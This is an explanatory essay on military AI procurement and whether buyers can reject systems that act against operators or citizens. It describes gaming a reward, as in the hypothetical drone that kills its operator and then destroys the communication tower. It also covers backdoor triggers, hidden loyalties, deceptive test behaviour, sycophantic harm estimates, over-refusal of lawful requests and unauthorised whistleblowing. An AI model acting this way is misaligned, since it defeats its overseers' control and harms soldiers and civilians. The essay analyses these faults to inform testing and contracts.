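# Can a military reject a faulty AI system?

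## What is the argument that a military should be able to return a faulty AI system?

Military procurement is the process by which armed forces and defence ministries obtain goods and services. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the usual cycle into six phases: assessing the need, writing technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting bids, choosing among the bids, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. Acceptance, the buyer's formal agreement that a product meets the contract, happens during delivery. Before acceptance, a buyer who finds that an aircraft falls short of its specified range can refuse it as nonconforming, meaning that it does not meet the contract's requirements. After acceptance, the buyer loses most rights to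 refuse the product.

Whether the same practice can extend to AI is a newer question. It is most pressing when a system works against the people it should serve, either the soldiers who use it or the citizens of the country that paid for it.

### What militaries now buy

Much of the AI that militaries use is office software. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial chat assistants. The portal offers Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok, making them available to some 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every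 day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 used generative AI of any kind. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly count higher than Mazol's total, presumably because the officials were counting different things. By either count, more than half the workforce has tried the portal. Mazol also said that the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

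Closer to the fighting are decision-support systems, software that analyses, ranks or recommends, including targets, but does not itself release a weapon. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, from the company Palantir, which merges intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping the military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. Stanley did not say how many of them the software had proposed, or how often it was wrong. (In November his office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America, so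 both names appear in recent documents.)

Militaries also buy vehicles that steer themselves. The US Air Force plans to field about 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. It buys the airframes from General Atomics and Anduril, and separately buys the software that flies the missions from a pool of six vendors. Officials call this "software sold separately" in the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

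### Who takes part, and what exactly they would send back

The argument involves five parties. The vendor builds and sells the system. A purchasing office writes the requirements, signs the contract and accepts the product. Testers gather evidence about how the system behaves and judge it against those requirements, work that the military calls test and evaluation. The operator is the military user who directs or relies on the system. Citizens are not party to the contract and may never know the system exists, but they can be harmed if it goes wrong.

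The roles of operator and purchaser overlap more in some countries than in others. Ukrainian units do part of the purchasing office's job themselves, because they can buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online marketplace that lists over 1,000 products. In the American and British systems, the people who sign for a product are usually not the people who will depend on it in combat, and they may tolerate a fault that a pilot would not.

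The buyer might be refusing a model, an agent or a deployed system, which are easy to confuse. A model is the trained AI, such as Gemini. An agent is a model with tools and memory that let it do tasks such as searching files or sending messages. A deployed system is the agents together with the people and the organisation that use them. A model that gives harmless answers in a chat window may do damage once someone connects it to a unit's records, and a sound agent may do damage in a headquarters where tired staff approve whatever it produces.

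Goussac and Boulanin describe military AI as typically an enabling technology inside a larger platform or process, and a single weapon may contain several such components. A complaint about a drone could therefore concern its airframe, its navigation software or the model that sorts its sensor data, each possibly from a different supplier, or the way the squadron uses it. Responsibility is even harder to assign on GenAI.mil, which the department's own workforce had used to create 100,000 agents by the spring of 2026. If one of those agents fails, the vendor can argue that the model it delivered was sound and that the customer built the faulty part.

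Some suppliers sell AI as a service, running the model on a cloud platform and updating it continually, so there is no physical product to send back. To return such a system, a military would stop using and paying for it, or insist on a corrected version. Because of the updates, the version that malfunctions in March may not be the one that the purchasing office accepted in January.

### The argument in five steps

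The case for a right of return runs as follows.

1. A buyer may refuse a product that does not meet its contract.
2. An AI system that acts against its operators, or against citizens, does not meet its contract.
3. The buyer can discover that a system behaves in this way.
4. The buyer can then stop using the system.
5. The threat of refusal therefore gives vendors a reason to build systems that people can control.

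This argument is reconstructed from separate writing on procurement, weapons testing and the power of software vendors, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of those writers.

The right to refuse looks like the safest part of the argument, since it is ordinary commercial practice, but its scope depends on the kind of contract, the rules that govern it, and whether someone has written down what the product must do. If the contract requires only "trustworthy" software, the buyer has little to measure a delivery against. Goussac and Boulanin want militaries to set explicit, testable and "contractable" requirements before they invite bids. They also want militaries to build their principles for responsible AI into those requirements then, because adding them later is harder.

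The argument depends more on the claim that a system acting against its own side is nonconforming. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives (CNAS, 2026). A misaligned system pursues some other objective, and may do so very competently. This is different from simple error. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts how a flight of F-22 fighters crossed the international date line in 2007 and their computers crashed because the code could not cope with the change of date. The aircraft lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. The defect was dangerous, and perhaps latent, meaning that it was present at acceptance but a reasonable inspection would not have found it. But the aircraft were not pursuing any objective. Someone drafting a contract for an AI agent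 has to consider requiring that the system not try to get around its owner, a term that a rifle contract does not need.

The argument is harder to extend to citizens, because they are not parties to the contract. The best available answer is Goussac and Boulanin's observation that procurement is also one way states carry out their legal obligations and policy commitments. A purchasing office can make protecting the public a requirement. Without that requirement, a product that harms the public may still conform to the contract.

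The buyer then has to find the fault. Acceptance tests were developed for hardware that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Machine learning systems are more opaque, and Goussac and Boulanin warn that testing gives only a partial picture of how these systems perform and fail. They conclude that buyers need to be able to check suppliers' claims themselves. Tests could also miss misalignment if a system behaved well only while testers were watching.

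Finding a fault is of little use to a military that cannot do without the product. *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar argument. It calls for the government to have the contractual and technical authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep essential operations running if relations with the vendor break down. A commentary in Fortune (2026) is more pessimistic about present arrangements, in which the government rents closed systems that it cannot fully control. It favours open-source models that the United States and its closest allies could audit and run themselves.

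The Air Force's drone programme shows how a military might be better placed to reject a faulty AI system. The government owns the architecture that connects the software to the aircraft, and every vendor must comply with it, so that one company's software can replace another's. The service can buy licences from any of the six vendors over six years. It will pay the full licence fee only if a vendor's product gives operators a combat capability that fits their needs and feedback, so a vendor loses money if its product disappoints them. This condition still falls short of a test for misalignment, because pilots may be happy with software whose faults have not yet appeared.

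That fee is also the closest thing to a working example of the incentive in the last step. Goussac and Boulanin add a gentler version: if states publish clear expectations, suppliers can design for them from the start and avoid costly refitting. Both mechanisms reward vendors for satisfying whatever the buyer measures, which raises a serious objection. Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, argues that penalties for failure produce teams that show fewer errors, not better engineers. He is criticizing public pressure to abandon weapons projects after bad headlines, but his argument also applies to a buyer's refusal. A vendor that could lose a contract over a misaligned system has a reason to fix it, but also a reason to keep quiet about what its own tests found. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how likely the buyer is to find out anyway.

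### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known illustration of such a fault is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a simulated drone was ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying missiles, and the operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

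No such simulation took place. Hamilton soon said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that. The story is therefore not evidence of how any actual drone behaves.

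It does show how a badly chosen objective could produce this kind of fault without any malice in the machine. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator vetoes three of the strikes. A drone that obeys earns seven points, and a drone that first kills the operator earns ten. If the trainers add a five-point penalty for killing the operator, doing so earns only five points, less than obeying, and they may think they have solved the problem. But wrecking the tower still earns ten, because they didn't think to penalize it.

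Paul Scharre, who helped write the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, gave a real example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). A program learning to play Tetris learned to avoid losing by pausing the game before the last brick fell. Scharre said such systems take directions literally or find ways to exploit the scoring, and rarely turn on a controller out of some higher understanding.

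People who work on military testing were mostly unimpressed by the alarm. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". Wood likewise argues at length that one of the main reasons to test a weapon before fielding it is to see whether it can do something like fire on its operator. A drone that did so would fail the review under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and would go back for more work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the review process "would have caught anything like this".

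This is right as an answer to the headlines. If the simulation had been real, it would have been a success for the testers, and sending the drone back to its designers is more or less what a right of return means in practice. Shanahan's confidence is harder to justify, since no drone of this kind ever went through the review. The story is also an easy case, because the fault is plainly visible in a simulator before anyone has bought the drone. After the first repair, the drone just attacks the tower instead of the operator, so a buyer who sends a system back for correction has to test the corrected version as if it were new.

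### Which steps are legal, technical and political

The law determines whether a buyer may refuse a nonconforming product and, ultimately, whether acting against operators or citizens makes a product nonconforming. Lawyers will need engineers to describe that behaviour in terms a tester can check, and discovering the fault is a technical problem.

Stopping use is partly a technical problem, because replacement software has to fit the aircraft or the network. But both stopping use and making that threat credible to vendors are mostly political problems. Someone senior has to decide to go without a tool that a force has come to rely on, possibly during a war. Maven's user base doubled within nine months, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a formal programme of record. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 presents adoption as a race in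 which "speed wins", as an article in Lawfare points out, and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Vendors may therefore reasonably doubt that the department would reject a capable system for imperfect alignment.

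## What would count as a fault?

Before a purchasing office can reject an AI system for acting against its operators or against citizens, someone has to write a requirement that a tester can check, and people inside a defence ministry would word it differently. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, expects engineers to define trustworthy AI by its resistance to tampering, operators by how well it works in the field, and lawyers by whether someone can explain its decisions and take the blame for them. Plummer, a former Army officer, wants the operators' definition to prevail, and suggests asking whether a system still works on a poor network and whether it fails gracefully. Both are sensible things to measure, but a system could pass both tests and still help its operator spy on the public.

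### Five kinds of fault

An AI agent that plans supply convoys might send trucks down a road that its own data showed was mined. The buyer would see the same wrecked trucks whatever caused the error, but the cause affects who can repair the system and what the contract should have required.

The agent may simply have misread the data, an ordinary kind of error that militaries have long experience with. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software stopped it from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, as CNAS recounts. Purchasing offices already know how to write requirements for this kind of fault, usually as a maximum error rate under stated conditions.

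The agent may instead have read the data correctly and chosen the road anyway because its training had rewarded fast deliveries, which would be misalignment. CNAS describes a game-playing agent that was trained to collect a coin in levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, not to collect the coin, and nothing in its training could have revealed the difference. Greater capability usually reduces a system's mistakes, but it may just make a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

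Tampering means that an adversary has altered the model or its training data, perhaps so that the agent picks a mined road whenever its orders contain a certain phrase. CNAS warns that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, so the buyer may not be able to tell which it has. The difference matters for the contract because a vendor might accept responsibility for faults caused by its own training methods but not for those caused by a foreign intelligence service.

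A hidden loyalty works in a similar way, but the culprit is on the buyer's own side. Someone at the vendor, or a faction within the government, has secretly trained the agent to serve their interests, so it sends a rival unit's convoys down the bad roads. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security, partly addresses this. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would cover a vendor that secretly changed the system after delivery. But a loyalty that was there from the start is not a modification, so a contract would need a separate term for it.

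Finally, the convoy may never leave because the agent refuses to plan it. The vendor trained it to avoid helping with warfare, so it is working as the vendor intended. Such refusals can be very common. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models, mostly from 2025, on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote to be realistic but likely to trigger a refusal. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of them and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary models are unsuitable. However, they also reported that one of the company's own models, tuned for military use, refused 96.7%.

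Some refusals come from filters that run alongside the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank answer to 12.8% of the questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to such filters. A contract that specified only the model's behaviour would not cover these refusals.

Nobody defends the other four faults, but plenty of people defend refusals, and some want more of them.

### Obedience and refusal

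*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. They obey the order perfectly, but a human soldier would have had a duty to disobey it. If the agents had refused, they would have saved everyone on the bus, and the president could have complained that they were defective.

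Protecting operators can conflict with protecting citizens. A system that obeys every operator is safe for operators, but it endangers citizens whenever an operator means them harm. If it instead refuses unlawful orders, it protects citizens, but its operator may be unable to tell a justified refusal from a malfunction, especially during a fight.

The first argument for obedience is accountability. The White House attributes public trust in the American military to an unbroken chain of command, in which troops answer to military and civilian leaders and those leaders answer to voters. A machine that picks which orders to follow is outside that chain. If it refuses because of a vendor's policy, an unelected company has made a military decision. The second argument is practical, since a commander dealing with a prisoner needs an answer. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which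 tests how well models know military rules, found few refusals overall, but those few tended to concern grave matters, such as when troops may engage or how they should handle detainees.

Even the official version of this argument has a limit, since the White House defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". But the chain protects citizens partly because the people in it can refuse orders. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and that some will refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. AI agents have no such fear, and enough of them would let a leader do without the reluctant humans. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent an "AI henchman" if it serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever that is advantageous. A henchman can look law-abiding for years, just as a drug smuggler might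 obey speed limits to avoid getting caught.

O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose law-following AI, meaning agents that are loyal to their users within the law and refuse to act illegally on their behalf. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current models can read the statutes themselves, which makes the idea much more practical. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want the government to verify that agents will obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to, before it gives them any official power. The agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons, and Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a possible precedent for this in Spanish law. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider law a more legitimate standard than a developer's values. This answers the complaint about unelected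 companies fairly well, because legislatures and courts would set the limits.

O'Keefe and colleagues list many problems that their proposal leaves open. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to be tested in court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, so a statute requiring agents to reject some of them might intrude on presidential power. Yet if agents had to accept them all, the president in the story could have a lawyer declare the killing lawful before giving the order. O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that having to prove that agents follow the law would slow the government's adoption of AI.

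Two further difficulties seem particularly serious for armed forces. First, whether an attack is legal often depends on facts that an agent may know only from its operator, such as who is inside a building. Second, an adversary who learned that a system refuses unlawful orders would have a reason to feed it false evidence that its orders were unlawful.

Outside the United States, a "lawful" standard may protect citizens even less. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* treats the standard as a problem for AI sales to governments everywhere. A state that has legalized persecution could buy an AI system that strictly follows the law and use it to persecute people.

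The most defensible requirement is probably that the agent obey by default, refuse only orders that are plainly criminal on the facts available to it, tell the operator that it is refusing, and then take no further action. The limit on further action matters because CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing among the forms that misalignment could take in national security work, and an agent that emailed classified plans to a newspaper would be dangerous even if its suspicions were correct. This rule would have stopped the attack on the bus. It would leave contested decisions about targets to humans, which is roughly the division of labour in Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, where the Pentagon keeps ultimate authority over lawful use and built-in limits serve as a backstop.

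### What the official texts require

American policy has addressed parts of this problem in three documents, each with its own vocabulary.

*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Department of Defense in February 2020, sets out five principles, of which the closest to a right of return is that AI be "governable". The department undertook to build systems that fulfil their intended functions, that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can "disengage or deactivate" if they show "unintended behavior". This is a good start on a contract term, but a tester would still need to know how quickly the system must shut down, which behaviour counts, and whose intentions are relevant, since the vendor intends a refusal and the department does not. In the story of the campaign bus, the agents did what the president intended, so on a literal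 reading they were governable.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued under its new name, is much more specific about refusals. Hegseth told officials to add standard "any lawful use" language to every AI services contract within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under that language, an intended refusal of a lawful request looks like a breach. He also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI, with benchmarks due in 90 days and the stated aim of excluding models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses".

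Misalignment gets far less attention. Hegseth refers to "imperfect alignment" without defining alignment. CNAS found a definition in the lexicon of the department's AI office, which describes alignment as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values". This leaves unclear whether the humans are the operators, their commanders or the public.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, has repeatedly criticized these terms. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that "any lawful use" lets the government act on its own interpretation of what is lawful, while a vendor that disagrees must wait months or years for a remedy. In an interview with Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, Tillipman added that the new default requires the government to justify adding oversight, which affects audit rights and testing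 obligations. If so, the clause could weaken the government's own ability to find faults. Tillipman also expects "model objectivity" to lead to formal protests over contract awards, because Hegseth made it a main criterion without defining it.

OpenAI's agreement with the department, which followed the department's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, shows how hard it can be to say whether a refusal is a fault. The published terms allow use for all lawful purposes, yet OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, asks which provision wins if a filter blocks a lawful request. The answer depends on unpublished contract language. Until someone settles the question, the department could treat a blocked request as a breach while OpenAI treats it as normal operation.

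After a public backlash, OpenAI also announced wording in the agreement that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This restricts the government's use of the product, so if an officer breaks the rule, the government is in breach and the software still conforms to the contract. The restriction therefore gives a purchasing office no ground for rejecting the system. To provide one, the contract would have to require some behaviour from the system itself, such as declining a request to compile files on protesters. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, would prohibit refusals based on a vendor's "discretionary policies". The phrase seems to leave room for refusals based on law, though Tillipman reads Hegseth's strategy as treating refusal behaviour in general as a potential barrier.

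The June presidential memorandum comes closest to a specification. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the White House defines each word:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
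- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.

A purchasing office could use these four standards. Ordinary error would count as a failure of reliability, and misalignment as a failure of steerability. But all four describe the government's control over the system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets "steerable" as steerable to the commander's intent, and an AI henchman would easily meet that standard.

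The memorandum covers citizens under a different heading, accountability. National security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. These are mostly duties of officials, so they set few requirements for a delivered product. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the language on civil liberties "lip service". That is harsh, but the language would give a purchasing office much less to write into a contract than the four definitions would.

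It is also unclear who would do this. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) complain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the White House pressed agencies to adopt new models quickly without naming an office responsible for assurance or directing funding to it.

### Writing a clause that a tester can check

A purchasing office that wants the convoy-planning agent might start with the sentence "the system must not act against its operators" and break it into three clauses. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real contract would need to justify them.

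> Clause 1. In 3,000 simulated missions that the government selects, the agent takes no action outside its written list of permissions. Two seconds after an operator sends a stop order, that list becomes empty.

Testers would count the missions in which the logs record a forbidden action, and even one would be a fault. Timing has to start when the operator sends the order, because an agent could otherwise pass by preventing the order from arriving, as the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story did by destroying the communication tower.

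An agent with a perfect score may still break the rule on later missions. If it breaks the rule with probability *p* on each mission, and the missions are independent, its chance of completing *n* missions without a breach is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean missions rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in a thousand. An army that ran 10,000 missions a month could still have ten breaches a month. The clause also does not cover harm that the agent does within its permissions. For example, the agent is allowed to choose a road, so choosing a mined one would not be a breach.

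> Clause 2. The agent reports at least 97% of the dangers that testers plant in its data. The share it omits rises by no more than one percentage point when reporting a danger would delay the convoy.

The testers run two sets of 2,000 missions that differ only in whether reporting a danger delays the convoy. An agent that just overlooks dangers should miss about as many in both sets. One that has learned to favor speed will tend to omit more when reporting them causes a delay. If a sound agent omits about 2% of dangers in either set, chance will make its omission rate more than one percentage point higher in the delay set in only about one test in 80. This is a crude way to separate misalignment from error, but the buyer can measure the result.

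This clause would probably miss tampering or a hidden loyalty, because a trigger phrase can't affect the score if it appears in none of the 4,000 missions. Testers can also plant only the dangers they think of. Both this clause and the permissions clause assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use.

> Clause 3. The agent refuses or evades no more than 2% of 500 lawful requests.

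The word "evades" covers models such as MiniMax M2, which FitzGerald and colleagues found gave vague or off-topic replies to 21.3% of the veterans' questions without openly refusing them. The threshold means little until the parties agree on the 500 requests, because the refusal rate depends on the questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions, but it averaged 94.3% correct on 519 multiple-choice questions that Johns and colleagues drew from the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, so it can hardly have refused many of those. Johns and colleagues checked their questions by hand to keep out violence that might set off a safety filter, whereas the veterans were looking for questions that would. A vendor would naturally prefer to be tested on Johns and colleagues' questions, while an operator would prefer the veterans' questions.

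The refusal clause also doesn't protect citizens, since an agent that agrees to everything gets a perfect score. To protect them, the contract would need to add a set of plainly unlawful requests, such as tracking a journalist without a warrant, and a minimum rate at which the agent must refuse them. In practice, the government's own lawyers would sort the requests into lawful and unlawful before testing began. If they wrongly classified tracking the journalist as lawful, an agent that refused to do it would count as faulty.

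## What does control mean for systems that inform the use of force?

A tester can time how long the convoy-planning agent takes to halt after a stop order. A clause that sets a stopping time is harder to write for software that recommends targets, because the software moves nothing that an operator could halt. It gives an officer a ranked list, and the officer sends an aircraft. The main American rules on control cover the aircraft and its missiles but mostly leave out the list.

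### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected.

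It can be hard to tell whether a human or a weapon chose a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then find and attack them one by one, it is no longer obvious that a human chose what they hit.

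The directive requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or prompt the operator for further input. Operators also need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

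Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. The undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering first review the design with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a similar group makes the second decision. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of waivers and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

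A purchasing office could turn much of this into contract terms. The limit on time and area is already close to a pass-or-fail test. Human judgment is harder to specify because the phrase has no formal definition. Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That is reasonable as policy, but it gives a buyer little to test a delivered system against.

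In June 2026 the White House told the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and ordered annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation.

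### The gap for decision-support systems

Directive 3000.09 covers semi-autonomous weapons that find potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank them by priority, such as a missile that ranks three ships. But because the directive applies only to weapons, it does not cover a program that ranks a thousand buildings for any aircraft in the region.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this exclusion falsely assumes that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact. They say the software shapes the decision before the human makes it. In their example, an analyst asks for ways to strike a target that is about to move. The system proposes a plan using a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm, which the commander and a military lawyer use to weigh the plan. If the estimate is too low, they can do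 their jobs properly and still approve a strike they would otherwise have refused.

Tampering or misalignment could make the estimate wrong, just as it could make a convoy planner faulty. A misaligned system may, for example, tell its users what they want to hear and play down civilian casualties that would complicate the mission. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed such technical failures in experiments with frontier models. They don't document a case in a fielded military system, so their memo gives better evidence that the gap exists than of how much harm has resulted from it.

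They want the department to extend the directive to decision-support systems. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Lawyers would review the system as they would a new weapon, and it would keep a readable record of its reasoning. They also want purchasing standards to cover reliability and monitoring. These standards would help a buyer most directly, because a purchasing office could refuse a product that kept no usable record.

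In Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. On this view, Maven supports a kill chain that humans control. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes nearly the opposite position and would treat the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

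That rule could be too broad, because weather forecasts also inform air strikes and shouldn't need approval from three senior officials. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm. Deptula's distinction is sound in principle, but it protects people only if the humans in the chain can actually overrule the software's output.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

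An operator can overrule an AI system only if they understand its output, have time to question it, can change or stop what follows, and can find out whether the stop worked. The air campaign against Iran in early 2026 is the largest test so far of whether people can do this with Maven. Evidence is limited because the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026).

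Some of Maven's output is easy to understand. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how computer vision puts a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video, so the user can look at the picture and disagree. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Putting everything on one map should leave them more time for analysis.

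A ranking is harder to check than a box around a detected object, because an analyst can see whether the box contains a truck but may have no good way to tell why that truck is fourth on the list. Maven also uses language models, reportedly including Anthropic's Claude during this campaign, which can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action.

Data can mislead an analyst too. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) recounts that strikes on the first day of the campaign killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. Maven's part in this has not been publicly established, and militaries made similar mistakes long before AI. But a reviewer who checked the building against the same old file would have found no discrepancy. Operators therefore need to know how old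 the information behind a recommendation is, and a contract could require the software to show them.

How long reviewers had for each target is also unknown, but we can estimate a range. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Over the whole campaign, the average was about 342 targets a day, based on a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. (Some accounts describe the total of 13,000 as strikes rather than targets, but a single target can take several strikes.) The table assumes that reviewers work in shifts around the clock, do nothing else, and each examine a different target.

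| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Time per target on the first day | Time per target on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 1, such as a single approving commander | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 14 hours |

Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, which would have allowed more time to review each one. But if reviewers rejected half of the software's proposals, they had to examine twice as many targets as they approved and had half as long for each.

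Twenty people is a realistic size for a targeting cell. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. CSIS rightly presents this as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it measures output rather than accuracy. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgment. The exercises can't establish that, because they mainly show how few people can do the work.

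If the department adopted Rosen and Anderson-Samways's rule, and the rule meant four separate ten-minute checks for each target, a thousand targets would take 40,000 minutes, or 56 people working 12-hour shifts. That is nearly three times the size of the new cell but a small fraction of the old one. The shortage of time seems to come mainly from how headquarters use the labour that the software saves. A right of return would therefore be of limited help, because a buyer can reject software that hides its sources but can't reasonably return it because a general gave the analysts only 90 seconds.

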